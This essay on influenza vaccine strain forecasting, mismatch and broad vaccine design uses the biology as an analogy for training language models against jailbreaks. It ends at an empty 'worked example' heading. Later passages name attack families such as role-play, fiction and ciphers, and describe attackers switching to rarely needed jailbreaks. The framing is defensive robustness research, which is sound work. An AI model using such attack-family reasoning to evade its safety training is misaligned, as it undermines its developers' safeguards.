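A committee needs to know how well each possible vaccine would match the strains that are coming. VaxSeer, a machine-learning system from MIT, forecasts both the strains and the match. As Gordon explains in *MIT researchers develop AI tool to improve flu vaccine strain selection* (2025), one part of the system predicts each strain's future share and another predicts the results of laboratory tests between vaccine strains and circulating strains. VaxSeer combines them into a coverage score, which works roughly like this:

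$$\text{coverage}(v) = -\sum_i \hat p_i\, D(v,i)$$

Here p̂_i is the predicted share of strain *i*, and D(v,i) is its antigenic distance from vaccine strain *v*. A perfect match scores 0, and worse matches score below 0. Suppose a new variant is predicted to make up 30% of viruses. A vaccine strain that matches the other 70% exactly but is four steps from the variant scores −1.2. A candidate one step from both the variant and the other viruses scores −1, so it is the better choice.

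The researchers applied VaxSeer to ten past seasons and compared its choices with WHO's. For H3N2, VaxSeer's choice had the better coverage score in nine seasons. For H1N1, it did at least as well in six. Gordon also reports that for 2016, VaxSeer chose a strain that WHO didn't recommend until the following year.

Beating WHO is a different test from beating persistence. The comparison with WHO also wasn't quite equal, because WHO had to choose strains that manufacturers could grow, while VaxSeer doesn't consider manufacturing. The researchers calculated the final scores from laboratory tests of antigenic match, since nobody can measure the effectiveness of a vaccine that was never given. Gordon reports that VaxSeer's predicted scores correlated strongly with real effectiveness, but the choices that differed from WHO's haven't been tested in people.

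The more recent *FluEvoFormer* (Agarwal, Yogarayan and Sayeed, 2026) forecasts future shares from the sequences of both surface proteins, using only data available before 1 February of each year. Its forecasts were more accurate than those of every alternative tested, including persistence, which reuses last season's shares as the forecast. Its vaccine choices had better coverage than the historical choices in nine of ten H3N2 seasons and seven of ten H1N1 seasons.

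Both systems were tested only on past seasons. Researchers who design a system already know how those seasons turned out, even if the system isn't given that information. Agarwal and colleagues' test also ran through 2021–22, so it included seasons when the COVID-19 pandemic disrupted the spread of flu. Publishing forecasts before each season would be a stronger test.

### How often vaccine strains have matched

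With hindsight, researchers can calculate what share of circulating viruses a vaccine strain matched. *Strain Matching of Seasonal Influenza Vaccines and Emergence of Neuraminidase Inhibitor Resistance* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2026) did this for China from October 2015 to September 2025, using the national laboratory's reports of which viruses resembled the strains WHO had recommended. A loss of titre of eightfold or more, or three twofold steps, counted as a poor reaction.

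| Group | Average match | Worst season |
|---|---|---|
| H1N1 | 96% | Above 90% whenever it circulated |
| H3N2, egg-based vaccine strain | 48% | 7%, in 2019–20 |
| H3N2, cell-based vaccine strain | 70% | 11%, in 2019–20 |
| B/Victoria | 64% | About 20%, in 2019–20 |

Keeping the previous season's strain works well for H1N1. WHO recommended the same H1N1 strain for the northern hemisphere from 2023–24 to 2025–26, and the match in China stayed above 90%. A good forecast would help most with H3N2, but He and colleagues found no clear pattern in which years its match was good or bad.

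These percentages depend on how large a fall in titre researchers count as a mismatch. *PREDAC-FluB* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counts two influenza B strains as different if the titre falls fourfold. If a vaccine's titre fell exactly fourfold against every circulating virus, it would have no coverage by that rule, but none of the viruses would count as poor reactors in the Chinese data. The figures also come from one country. A poor match doesn't always mean a poor forecast, because a new strain can appear after the decision or the vaccine virus can change during production.

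### A late variant in 2014–15

In February 2014, WHO recommended a virus like A/Texas/50/2012 as the H3N2 strain for the Northern Hemisphere vaccine. A new H3N2 group, 3C.2a, began to spread over the following months, and by winter most H3N2 viruses in the United States differed antigenically from the vaccine strain. The CDC estimated that the vaccine was only 19% effective that season.

In September 2014, WHO changed the H3N2 strain for the 2015 southern hemisphere vaccine, but manufacturers had already made the northern one. Laboratories had therefore detected the change in the virus before the northern winter, but too late to update that winter's vaccine.

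### Vaccine strains that change in eggs

Influenza attaches to sugars on the surface of cells, and the sugars in a chicken egg differ from those in a human airway. A human virus that grows in eggs tends to acquire mutations that help it attach to the egg's sugars. Some of these mutations are near the places where antibodies bind, so the vaccine may train the immune system on a slightly different virus from the one WHO chose.

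For example, the 3C.2a viruses had a sugar on HA that blocked some antibodies. When manufacturers grew one of these viruses in eggs for later vaccines, it lost the sugar. Vaccinated people then made antibodies that recognised the vaccine virus better than the viruses they were likely to catch.

The Chinese data suggest the problem is common. Egg-based H3N2 strains matched 48% of viruses, and cell-based strains matched 70%. WHO chooses both at the same meetings, using the same evidence about which viruses will circulate, so forecasting errors probably explain little of the difference.

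*Population immunity, post-vaccine and post-infection antibody responses to influenza A (H3N2)* (Cheng, Leung and colleagues, 2026) compared people in Hong Kong who received egg-based vaccines with others who received a recombinant vaccine, made without eggs or live virus. Both vaccines contained HA from the J.2 group. After vaccination, the average antibody titre against subclade K was 29 in the egg-based group and 75 in the recombinant group. But the groups were small, the recombinant group was younger, and the recombinant vaccine contains three times as much HA as a standard dose, so eggs may explain only part of the difference.

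### Subclade K: the missed forecast

In February 2025, WHO chose two H3N2 strains for the northern hemisphere's 2025–26 vaccine, both from subclade J.2. *Interim Estimates of 2025–26 Seasonal Influenza Vaccine Effectiveness* (Maloney, Reeves and colleagues, 2026) reports that the CDC first identified subclade K in June. Subclade K had seven more hemagglutinin (HA) mutations than J.2. *Influenza A/H3N2 epidemiology in England during the 2025 to 2026 season* reports that subclade K's share of H3N2 viruses in Europe rose from less than 1% on 2 July to 94% by 13 December.

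The odds that an H3N2 virus belonged to subclade K rose from below 1:99 to about 16:1 in 164 days. That is an increase of more than 1,500-fold, or a doubling at least every 16 days on average. The natural logarithm of 1,500 is 7.3, so in the fitness model, subclade K's advantage over less than half a year was almost five times the yearly advantage in the earlier example. Some of the rise may have come from travellers bringing the virus to Europe, which would make the model overestimate subclade K's fitness.

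Australia had an unusually long flu season, and Japan had an early epidemic that closed schools. England's season started earlier than in any non-pandemic year since 2003–04 (Kirsebom, Thompson and colleagues, 2025, *Early influenza virus characterisation and vaccine effectiveness in England in autumn 2025*).

Nobody could have named subclade K in February, but forecasters might have chosen its parent, J.2.4. Tests with ferret serum suggest that choosing J.2.4 would have helped considerably. *Extended influenza seasons in Australia and New Zealand in 2025* reports that 204 of 205 Australian subclade K viruses reacted at least eightfold less strongly than the J.2 vaccine strain to serum against that strain. With serum against a J.2.4 strain, only seven of the 205 showed a reduction that large. Tests in England were less encouraging, as only four of eight subclade K viruses reacted within fourfold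 of a similar J.2.4 strain.

In February, even a forecaster who expected J.2 to decline would have had to guess which of its branches would replace it. J.2.4 had appeared only the previous autumn, and with a three-month delay in sequencing, forecasters had little data on it. Another branch, J.2.3, had appeared at about the same time and was changing in a different antigenic direction.

### Subclade K: the exaggerated warning

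By September 2025, forecasters could see that subclade K was spreading, but they didn't yet know how badly the vaccine would perform against it. The strain's mutations and the ferret tests both suggested a severe mismatch with the vaccine. Ruth Harvey of the Francis Crick Institute, which houses WHO's collaborating centre in London, told Gavi (*What happened to the feared 'subclade K' flu strain?*, 2026) that it had been reasonable at the time to expect low vaccine effectiveness.

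In *Assessment of human immunity to A/H3N2 influenza subclade K during 2025 emergence*, Harvey, Welsh and colleagues (2026) then tested serum from 243 people in Britain and Norway, aged 1 to 105. On their map of ferret results, subclade K was about three steps from the vaccine strains. But most of the people already had antibodies that recognised it, and no age group had notably little immunity. In 25 British adults who gave blood before and after the 2025–26 vaccine, titres rose significantly against every H3N2 virus tested. Most had titres above 40 afterwards, the level that usually corresponds to a 50% lower risk of infection.

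In the Hong Kong results, titres were lower against subclade K than against a J.2 vaccine strain, and the drop was again smaller in people than in ferrets. The table gives the size of each drop.

| Source of the serum | Fall in titre |
|---|---|
| Ferrets infected with the egg-grown vaccine strain, England | More than 32-fold |
| Ferrets infected with the cell-grown vaccine strain, England | At least 8-fold |
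| Hong Kong residents with high titres against J.2 | 3.3-fold |
| Hong Kong residents after a recombinant vaccine | 2.8-fold |
| Hong Kong residents after an egg-based vaccine | 2.3-fold |

Adults have some antibodies from earlier infections and vaccinations that bind to parts of HA unchanged in subclade K. However, there are large differences between people that the averages don't show. Cheng and colleagues selected 14 people with high titres against J.2. In nine, the titre against subclade K was at most twofold lower, but in four it was at least 32-fold lower, as in the ferrets.

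People can also have antibodies that recognise a virus but not have enough of them. A person whose titre is 80 against J.2 and 3.3 times lower against subclade K has a titre of about 24 against K, which a laboratory can detect but is well below 40. This helps explain why other surveys were less reassuring. Guiomar, Henriques and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-sectional study on protective antibodies against influenza A virus subtypes*, tested 882 serum samples collected in Portugal in August 2025. They estimated that 61.8% of people had a titre of at least 40 against J.2, but only 14.8% had one that high against subclade K. In Hong Kong, Cheng and colleagues estimated that immunity was low against both, at 16.5% of the population for subclade K and 19.8% for J.2.

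The British and Norwegian samples may overstate immunity in the general population because they included 73 older people who had received the previous season's vaccine and 46 adults who had received the new one. *Near real-time data on the human neutralizing antibody landscape to influenza virus* tested 302 samples from late 2025 and found that many people had lower titres against subclade K.

Researchers still disagree about why subclade K spread so fast. Harvey and colleagues doubt that it gained an advantage by escaping people's immunity. CIDRAP's *Last year's 'super flu' was not deadlier in ICU patients, data show* reports that a French team studied 726 intensive care patients and found subclade K no deadlier than other influenza. The team suggests that its impact came mainly from lower immunity in the population. This explanation fits better with Bloom's finding that strains spread faster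 when more people have low titres against them. Even when most people have some antibodies against a virus, it can spread quickly if enough people have too few.

The difference between ferrets and people matters for AI experiments too. A small model trained on one attack family is somewhat like a ferret that has had one infection. A commercial model has been through many rounds of safety training, so it may resist a new attack better than an experiment on the small model suggests. The developer can check this by trying the attack on the current model instead of inferring the danger from how different the attack looks.

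### How well the vaccine worked

Most estimates of vaccine effectiveness compare patients who test positive for influenza with patients who have similar symptoms but test negative. If the vaccine works, fewer of the positive patients will have had it. Effectiveness is then

$$\text{VE} = 1 - \frac{\text{odds of vaccination among positive patients}}{\text{odds of vaccination among negative patients}}$$

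In one American network, 735 of 2,038 hospital patients with influenza had been vaccinated against it, compared with 9,779 of 24,845 patients without influenza. The odds of having been vaccinated were 0.56 and 0.65, which gives a vaccine effectiveness of 13%. The estimate rose to 31% after the researchers adjusted for age, place, date of illness and other differences between the groups. Because adjustments can change the estimate this much and studies make them differently, small differences between studies mean little.

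The table's estimates for the United States come from Maloney and colleagues. Those for Europe come from *Influenza vaccine effectiveness from nine studies during drifted A(H3N2) subclade K predominance* (Lucaccioni, Marques and colleagues, 2026), with one figure as corrected in *Author's correction for Euro Surveill. 2026;31(7)* (2026). Those for China come from *Modest protection from vaccination against influenza A(H3N2) subclade K* for Beijing and *Northern Hemisphere 2025/26 influenza vaccine effectiveness* for Suzhou. None of the studies measured infection itself, because people with mild or no symptoms rarely see a doctor.

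| Place | People and virus | Outpatient illness | Hospital admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | All ages, any influenza | 24% and 36% in two networks | 31% |
| United States | Children, H3N2 | 35% and 2% in two networks | 38% |
| Europe | Adults aged 18–64, influenza A | 26–44% | 2–29% |
| Europe | All ages, subclade K | 38–41% | 50% |
| Beijing | Outpatients, any influenza | 23.5% | Not measured |
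| Suzhou | Patients of 25 hospitals, any influenza | About 50% | About 20%, not statistically significant |

In England, early estimates of vaccine effectiveness against emergency visits and hospital admissions were 72–75% for children and 32–39% for adults. Kirsebom and colleagues considered this effectiveness typical for H3N2, but they measured it soon after vaccination, before protection had time to fade. England also mainly uses enhanced vaccines instead of standard egg-based ones, which may have raised effectiveness.

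The estimate of 50% for subclade K in European hospitals is less certain than it looks. The same hospital network estimated only about 21% against H3N2 as a whole, even though 91% of the H3N2 viruses it sequenced were subclade K. The network sequenced only 13% of its H3N2 cases, so the higher figure may be partly due to chance or to which samples the laboratories sequenced.

The vaccine therefore performed much better than expected from a 32-fold loss of titre, but the results were less reassuring in some places. Lucaccioni and colleagues found effectiveness similar to that in other seasons, while Maloney and colleagues found it lower than in recent seasons. Among American adults, estimated effectiveness against outpatient illness from H3N2 was 11%, with an interval from −18% to 33%, so the vaccine may have given them little or moderate protection.

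Influenza B makes the ferret results seem an even less reliable guide to effectiveness. Most of the American B viruses sequenced that season belonged to C.3.1, one of the groups that had lost three or four steps against the old vaccine strain in WHO's tests. But in the largest American network, the vaccine was 63% effective against outpatient influenza B in adults, compared with 34% for influenza A.

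## How much does a vaccine protect against strains it does not contain?

Flu vaccines usually keep much of their effect against strains that differ from the ones they contain. In the studies below, a mismatched vaccine gave half to four-fifths as much protection as a matched one. These figures are averages that include seasons when the vaccine barely worked against the main strain.

### Protection with and without a match

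*Comparing influenza vaccine efficacy against mismatched and matched strains* (Tricco, Chit and colleagues, 2013) combined 34 placebo-controlled trials covering nearly 95,000 healthy participants. Such trials measure efficacy by directly comparing illness rates in the vaccine and placebo groups. The review counted a virus as mismatched if its titre with ferret serum was at least fourfold lower than the vaccine strain's, or if its subtype or lineage was not in the vaccine.

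Two later reviews pooled test-negative studies, which compare vaccination among patients with and without influenza. *Variable influenza vaccine effectiveness by subtype* (Belongia, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) pooled 56 of these studies. *Seasonal Influenza Vaccine Effectiveness in Persons Aged 15–64 Years* (Martins, Santos and colleagues, 2023) also pooled trials, in a separate analysis.

| Review | Evidence | Matched (95% interval) | Mismatched (95% interval) |
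|---|---|---|---|
| Tricco and colleagues | Trials, live vaccine, young children | 83% (75–88) | 54% (28–71) |
| Tricco and colleagues | Trials, inactivated vaccine, adults | 65% (54–73) | 52% (37–63) |
| Belongia and colleagues | Test-negative studies, H3N2, all ages | 33% (22–43) | 23% (2–40) |
| Martins and colleagues | Trials, ages 15–64 | 55% (43–65) | 39% (24–52) |
| Martins and colleagues | Test-negative studies, ages 15–64 | 45% (39–51) | 35% (29–41) |

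The gap was wider in *Influenza Vaccine Effectiveness in the Netherlands from 2003/2004 through 2013/2014*, which covered 11 seasons. Effectiveness was 40% (18–56) when the vaccine at least partly matched the circulating strains and 20% (−5 to 38) when it didn't.

A match therefore helps, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. The intervals overlap in four of the five rows. Among adults in the trials, the inactivated vaccine did slightly better against mismatched influenza A (64%) than matched (61%), probably by chance. Most of the test-negative studies that Martins and colleagues pooled had a serious risk of bias, often because researchers hadn't checked vaccination records.

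Influenza vaccine effectiveness depended more on the type of virus than on whether the vaccine matched the circulating strain. Belongia and colleagues estimated effectiveness at 61% against the H1N1 viruses that have circulated since 2009 and 54% against influenza B. Effectiveness against H3N2 was lower than both, even when the vaccine matched, and a mismatch lowered it by only another ten percentage points.

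The averages also combine small mismatches with large ones. In young children, the live vaccine was 79% effective against matched influenza B, 62% against B viruses that had drifted within the vaccine's lineage, and 34% against B viruses from the other lineage. These estimates are imprecise, but their order is what we would expect if protection declines as viruses differ more from the vaccine strain.

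In a bad season, very little protection may remain. During the 2014–15 season, when the drifted 3C.2a group spread, pooled vaccine effectiveness against H3N2 was 7%, with an interval from −32% to 34%. An American network found that the vaccine gave almost no protection against 3C.2a that season, but 44% protection against 3C.3b, another H3N2 group that resembled the vaccine strain.

### Why laboratory distance is a loose guide

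One reason is that most studies classify each virus as matched or mismatched rather than using its distance from the vaccine strain. With a fourfold cut-off, a virus one twofold step from the vaccine strain is a match, while viruses two and five steps away are both mismatches. Belongia and colleagues add that laboratories run the tests differently and that results vary between tests. Some viruses near the cut-off must therefore be misclassified, which makes the difference in protection between the two categories look smaller than it is.

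A given loss of titre also matters more to some people than to others. Suppose that protection at titre *T* follows a simple curve through the usual benchmark, 50% protection at a titre of 40:

$$\text{protection}(T) = \frac{T}{T+40}$$

For someone whose titre against the vaccine strain is 640, the titre against a virus two antigenic steps away is 160, and protection falls from 94% to 80%. For someone who starts at 80, protection against the same virus falls from 67% to 33%, a drop more than twice as large in percentage points.

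Gupta, Alugupalli and Cowell (2026) note in *Low effectiveness of influenza vaccines vis-à-vis mechanism of protection by vaccines* that a titre of 40 often overestimates protection, particularly in children and older people, and is a poor guide to protection from the live vaccine. The standard test also misses antibodies against neuraminidase, the virus's other surface protein, and these antibodies can protect too.

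Laboratory tests can miss a mismatch if they compare circulating viruses with the original reference virus instead of the strain used in the vaccine. *Low 2012–13 Influenza Vaccine Effectiveness Associated with Mutation* (Skowronski, Janjua and colleagues, 2014) linked a season of low effectiveness in Canada to changes in the egg-grown vaccine strain. The circulating viruses hadn't drifted, so a comparison with the reference virus would have shown a good match.

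Laboratory tests can also underestimate protection. In the 2024–25 season, ferret serum raised against the H3N2 vaccine strains reacted weakly with many circulating viruses. Yet Cifo, Mateo‐Urdiales and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Influenza Vaccines in Italy in the 2024/2025 Season*, estimated effectiveness in primary care at 60% (41–74) against H3N2, about the same as the 54% (34–69) against H1N1. In hospitals, the estimate was lower for H3N2 (46%) than for H1N1 (64%). Few of the patients had been vaccinated, so neither comparison is precise.

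The best evidence that distance does predict protection comes from a measure based on genetic sequences. *Influenza evolution and H3N2 vaccine effectiveness, with application to the 2014/2015 season* uses *p*, the share of amino acids that differ between vaccine and virus in the most changed of the sites where antibodies bind. Among adults, average effectiveness followed the line

$$E = 0.466 - 2.417\,p$$

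A perfectly matched vaccine gives 47% protection. In a site with 21 amino acids, one change lowers this to about 35%, two changes to 24%, and four to roughly zero. The fitted line accounts for three-quarters of the variation in the estimates (R² = 0.75). This relationship is much closer than the pooled reviews suggest, perhaps partly because mismatch is measured on a scale instead of in two categories. However, the line was fitted to past seasons, and predicting the next season is harder.

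The scale researchers use to measure the distance between strains may not matter much for predicting antibody responses. *Different antigenic distance metrics generate similar predictions of influenza vaccine response breadth* compared four scales, based on the years between strains, their sequences, the chemistry of their amino acids, and antigenic maps. The scales agreed only moderately, but they gave similar predictions of how well people's antibodies would recognise other strains after vaccination. The study measured antibodies, so it can't show which scale best predicts illness.

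### The strain a person met first

All these measures compare two viruses and don't account for the person being vaccinated. People's immune systems tend to keep responding to features of the flu strains they encountered early in life, which immunologists call imprinting. *Immune Imprinting Across Respiratory Virus Infection, Vaccination, and Passive Immunization* (Szuster-Ciesielska, 2026) describes an American example from 2015–16, when the vaccine was only 22% effective against H1N1 among adults born between 1958 and 1979, compared with 61% in everyone else. The researchers suspected that an H1N1 strain from the late 1970s had imprinted that generation.

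Early exposure to one flu strain can also protect against others. HA proteins fall into two broad groups, and the avian viruses H5N1 and H7N9 belong to different ones. People whose first infection was probably with a virus from H5N1's group had a 75% lower risk of severe H5N1 disease. Similarly, those whose first infection was probably with a virus from H7N9's group had a lower risk of severe H7N9 disease. Researchers inferred the first infection from each person's year of birth, so they couldn't confirm it for any individual.

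Szuster-Ciesielska separates two effects that these studies measure together. Memory of an old strain is useful when a new strain shares some of its features. A preference for the old strain's features may do harm by weakening the response to new features. The evidence for protection supports the value of memory but doesn't show that the preference helps.

### How one vaccine can help or hinder the next

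Previous vaccinations have a similar effect. Derek Smith and colleagues proposed the antigenic distance hypothesis to explain why repeated vaccination had helped in some studies and not in others. *Modeling the effects of updating the influenza vaccine* (Smith, Lapedes and colleagues, 2000) explains the hypothesis by treating strains as points in a space, where each strain stimulates the immune cells within a certain radius. Wu and colleagues later used the hypothesis in their model of strain selection.

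When two successive vaccines protect against some of the same strains, antibodies from the first clear some of the second. The second vaccine then adds less protection against strains that the first does not cover. If one of those strains causes an epidemic, a person who received both vaccines is less protected than someone who received only the second.

Smith and colleagues simulated this with groups of 200 virtual people. In the table, the old and new vaccine strains are one twofold step apart.

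| Epidemic strain | New vaccine only | Old vaccine in both years | Old vaccine, then new |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step from the new strain, two from the old | 98% | 22% | 72% |
| Two steps from the new strain, one from the old | 45% | 72% | 94% |
| Two steps from both | 45% | 22% | 62% |

Having had the old vaccine lowers the new one's efficacy from 98% to 72% in the first row, but raises it from 45% to 94% in the second. The last row shows a benefit from two vaccines that lie in different directions from the epidemic strain, even though neither is close to it.

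For every simulated epidemic strain, even those closer to the old vaccine, updating the vaccine was at least as good as repeating it. WHO's advisers have usually waited for a fourfold difference, or two twofold steps, before updating. The simulation suggests that people who are vaccinated every year might benefit from an update after one step. However, Smith and colleagues also note that waiting until the strains are further apart reduces interference when the vaccine is updated, so the best policy over several years may differ from the best policy for a single year.

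The hypothesis fitted the data it was built to explain, which came from outbreaks in two older studies. The model's predictions of the efficacy of repeated vaccination relative to first vaccination correlated strongly with the observed values (r = 0.87), but its predictions of absolute efficacy were inaccurate. This suggests that the vaccines differed in ways the model left out.

Data from Canada tested the hypothesis more strictly. In 2014–15, the H3N2 vaccine strain was the same as the year before, but the circulating virus had drifted. Szuster-Ciesielska reports that effectiveness was 65% in people vaccinated only that season and −33% in people vaccinated in both seasons. The negative figure means that vaccinated people had higher odds of influenza than unvaccinated people. As the hypothesis predicts, interference from the earlier vaccination didn't appear in seasons when the vaccine strain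 had changed or when all the strains were similar.

People who were also vaccinated the season before usually get somewhat less protection from a flu vaccine. *Does repeated influenza vaccination attenuate effectiveness?* (Jones-Gray, Robinson and colleagues, 2023) pooled 41 studies and compared people vaccinated in two consecutive seasons with people vaccinated only in the current one. Effectiveness was lower in the first group by 18 percentage points for H3N2 (11–26), 9 for H1N1 (1–16) and 7 for influenza B (0–14). People vaccinated in both seasons were still better protected than people vaccinated in neither, and the researchers saw no reason to stop recommending yearly vaccination.

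They rated the certainty of this evidence as low or very low, partly because every study was observational, and people who get vaccinated every year may differ from those who don't. The loss could also arise because a vaccine that prevents infection also prevents the immunity that infection would have left, so regularly vaccinated people could be more vulnerable when the virus drifts. But there is direct evidence that the response itself weakens. *Repeated influenza vaccination results in blunting rather than back-boosting of antibody responses*, from July 2026, found that repeated vaccination blunted antibody responses to H3N2 instead of raising antibodies against older strains.

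### Adding strains

Vaccine designers can try to protect against more strains by adding strains to the vaccine, by targeting parts of the virus that change little, or by building composite proteins that combine features of many strains. Adding strains is the simplest approach and the only one in routine use, but designers have to know which strains to add. Targeting the stable parts of a virus would require much less forecasting, if the immune response to those parts is strong enough to protect. Designers of composite proteins still need a good sample of existing strains, but they can cover it with fewer components.

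For years, flu vaccines contained one influenza B strain although two lineages circulated, and the choice of lineage was often wrong. Gupta and colleagues describe how WHO recommended adding a strain from the other lineage for the 2012–13 season. The second strain was needed because protection against the missing lineage could be low. The live vaccine, for example, was only 34% effective against it in young children. Nobody has detected B/Yamagata, one of the two lineages, since March 2020, and manufacturers began dropping it from vaccines in 2024–25.

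Adding a strain to a vaccine helps only if that strain circulates. Martins and colleagues were surprised to find that vaccines with four strains were less effective (34%) than matched vaccines with three (48%). This suggests that matching the dominant virus matters more than the number of strains. It doesn't mean the fourth strain did harm, because the studies took place in different seasons and populations.

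### Strains that fill the gap

Vaccinating against some strains of pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis, changed which strains spread. The bacterium has more than 90 types, called serotypes, which differ in the coating that antibodies recognise. Prevnar 7, introduced for American children in 2000, covered the seven that caused most of the serious infections. According to Quanta Magazine's *Vaccines Are Pushing Pathogens to Evolve* (2018), the vaccine almost eliminated infections with those seven, but rarer serotypes replaced them, notably 19A.

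*Sustained Reductions in Invasive Pneumococcal Disease in the Era of Conjugate Vaccine* (Pilishvili et al., 2010) measured the shift. The figures are yearly cases of invasive disease per 100,000 Americans of all ages.

| Cause | 1998–99 | 2007 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seven covered serotypes | 15.5 | 1.0 | −14.5 |
| Serotype 19A | 0.8 | 2.7 | +1.9 |
| All serotypes | 24.4 | 13.5 | −10.9 |

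Disease from the covered serotypes fell by 14.5 cases per 100,000, but total disease fell by only 10.9. An increase in disease from other serotypes cancelled about a quarter of the gain. The vaccine was still a clear success because the replacement serotypes caused less disease than the ones they displaced.

In 2010, Prevnar 13 added 19A and five more serotypes, and serotypes it did not contain then spread. Overall disease in the United States fell again. In England and Wales, infections in children declined, but Quanta Magazine reports that invasive disease in older adults rose above its level before Prevnar 7. This may be because the serotypes children now carry are better at causing disease in adults. Researchers couldn't have known this beforehand, because those serotypes had been rare.

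Replacement doesn't require new mutations, because the uncovered serotypes already exist and benefit from losing their competitors. A vaccine can also favour mutants of the strain it targets. Modern whooping cough vaccines contain a few proteins from the bacterium, often including one called pertactin. In Australian samples, the share of bacteria that didn't produce pertactin rose from 5% in 2008 to 78% in 2012. In Taiwan, the share of infected children whose hepatitis B virus had a mutation in the protein the vaccine targets rose from 7.8% in 1984 to 23.1% in 1999. However, hepatitis B has continued to decline worldwide, and researchers dispute whether these mutants matter much. A mutant can become common among the remaining infections while the vaccine keeps the total number of infections low.

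Vaccines that prevent illness without stopping transmission may favor more dangerous strains. Two vaccines against Marek's disease, a viral disease of chickens, have lost effectiveness, and farmers now use a third. In an experiment with 200 birds, vaccinated chickens shed more of the deadliest strains than unvaccinated chickens did, but less of the mildest. A strain that kills its host quickly normally has little time to spread, but vaccination kept the birds alive while they continued to shed it.

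The researchers Andrew Read and David Kennedy say a vaccine should provoke responses against several targets at once, because a pathogen is unlikely to change all of them together. People vaccinated against tetanus, for example, make about 100 different antibodies against it. Read and Kennedy also say a vaccine should cover all the known types where possible, including rare or mild ones. A developer who trains a model against only the most popular jailbreaks may face a version of the pneumococcal problem, because attackers can switch to families of jailbreaks that were already available but rarely needed.

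### Aiming at parts that change little

The HA protein has a head, which changes quickly, and a stalk, which changes much less. Ordinary vaccines mainly provoke antibodies against the head. To redirect the response towards the stalk, researchers take a familiar stalk from a human virus and attach heads from bird viruses that people have never encountered, using a different head for each dose. The immune system recognises only the stalk each time, so the antibody response to the stalk grows stronger.

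Szuster-Ciesielska describes the first human trial of this approach, a phase 1 study of 66 adults aged 18 to 39. The vaccines were safe and produced strong, lasting antibodies against the stalk. Results were best with AS03, an adjuvant (an ingredient that strengthens the immune response). The trial was too small to show whether the antibodies prevent influenza, and they may protect less well than antibodies against the head.

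A vaccine can trigger immune responses without protecting against illness. The Israeli company BiondVax built its M-001 vaccine from nine short fragments that vary little between flu strains. Earlier trials had found immune responses to it, but in October 2020 the company reported that, in a phase 3 trial of more than 12,000 people aged 50 and over, M-001 had reduced neither the number nor the severity of flu illnesses compared with placebo.

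An adjuvant can broaden the immune response even when the vaccine contains an ordinary strain. In a 2026 study, one dose of H1N1 pandemic vaccine with the adjuvant AS03 increased antibodies against the avian virus H5N1 by 3.7-fold, compared with 1.3-fold for a seasonal vaccine without an adjuvant. The two vaccines also differed in other ways, and recent seasonal vaccination weakened the response to the adjuvanted one.

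More than 100 broadly protective flu vaccines are in development, and none has a licence.

### Composite antigens and the HIV mosaic trials

Composite proteins may let one vaccine component represent many strains. The COBRA flu candidates use a computed HA sequence that combines the most common features of many strains. The sequence is built in several rounds so that heavily sampled outbreaks don't dominate. These candidates have produced broad antibodies in mice and ferrets. Another candidate, TX98-129, splices together the HA genes of four swine viruses. The most thorough test of a composite design in people involved HIV.

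HIV varies so much that no short list of natural strains could represent it. Fischer and colleagues (2007), in *Polyvalent vaccines for optimal coverage of potential T-cell epitopes in global HIV-1 variants*, therefore designed proteins by computer. T cells, some of which kill infected cells, recognise short fragments of protein, and the researchers treated every run of nine amino acids as a possible target. If V is a set of vaccine proteins and S is a collection of natural HIV sequences, the quantity to maximise is, in essence,

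$$C(V)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\frac{|K(s)\cap K(V)|}{|K(s)|}$$

Here K(s) is the set of nine-amino-acid fragments in sequence *s*, and K(V) is the set found in at least one vaccine protein. C(V) is the average share of a virus's fragments that the vaccine contains. A protein of 500 amino acids has 492 overlapping fragments, and a single mutation can alter nine of them, so ten well-separated mutations would remove about 18% of the matches.

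A computer recombined pieces of natural sequences, kept the combinations that improved coverage, and repeated the process. The resulting proteins, called mosaics, resemble natural ones but needn't exist in any virus. For Gag, one of HIV's internal proteins, four mosaics matched 74% of the fragments in a worldwide collection, while a single natural protein matched 37%. Part of that advantage came from using four proteins instead of one.

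Early tests were promising, and two large trials followed. *Evaluation of a mosaic HIV-1 vaccine* (Barouch et al., 2018) reported that a mosaic regimen produced immune responses in people and that two-thirds of vaccinated monkeys remained uninfected after six exposures to a related virus.

| Trial | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Imbokodo | About 2,600 young women in southern Africa | Efficacy of 14%, with an interval from −22% to 40% |
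| Mosaico | About 3,900 men and transgender people in the Americas and Europe | Stopped in January 2023 because the vaccine didn't prevent infection |

The regimens used a harmless cold virus to deliver mosaic genes, and the later doses added proteins from HIV's outer surface. Imbokodo's confidence interval is consistent with a modest benefit. Mosaico's results made such a benefit less likely, though that trial studied a different population and included an additional mosaic protein in the later doses.

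The coverage objective gives every fragment equal credit for matching. It does not account for whether infected cells display the fragment, whether T cells respond to it strongly, or whether that response can stop HIV from establishing an infection. A vaccine could score perfectly and still produce the wrong kind of immunity. The coverage scores in *Jailbreak-Zero* have a similar limit, because they measure the attacks a developer has collected, not what a model learns from them.

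Both trials compared a mosaic vaccine with a placebo, so they don't show that mosaics are worse than natural proteins. If T cells and antibodies of the kind these vaccines produce can't block HIV, a regimen made from natural sequences would have failed too. To isolate the effect of coverage, a trial would have to give one group mosaics and another group natural proteins, in a regimen already known to protect against at least some strains.

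## Should training aim at the expected attacks or at a wide range?

A developer can train a model mainly against the attacks that seem most likely, or spread the same effort over many attack families. Narrow training works well if the forecast is right and attackers keep using those attacks. Broad training usually gives less protection against the most likely family but limits the damage when the forecast is wrong.

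### Three rules for weighting attacks

Let L_i(θ) be the model's average loss on attack family *i*, and let w_i be that family's share of the training distribution Q. Training then minimises

$$\sum_i w_i\,L_i(\theta)$$

Under the forecast rule, w_i is the share of later attacks that the developer expects from family *i*. These weights minimise the risk after release if the forecast is exact and the training attacks in each family resemble the later ones. A developer who retrains frequently needs to forecast only a short period.

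The equal-weight rule gives each of *n* families a share of 1/*n*. It needs no forecast, but the result depends on how the developer counts families. Splitting role-play into "personas" and "fiction" raises its total share from 1/*n* to 2/(*n* + 1), even though the attacks are the same.

The worst-case rule minimises the highest loss in any family:

$$\min_\theta \max_i L_i(\theta)$$

In practice, the weight moves during training to whichever attack family currently does the most damage. Splitting a family into several matters much less with this objective, but one family that training barely improves can dominate. If cipher attacks succeed 60% of the time whatever the developer does, the maximum stays at 60%, and progress on the other families doesn't improve the objective.

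### A worked example

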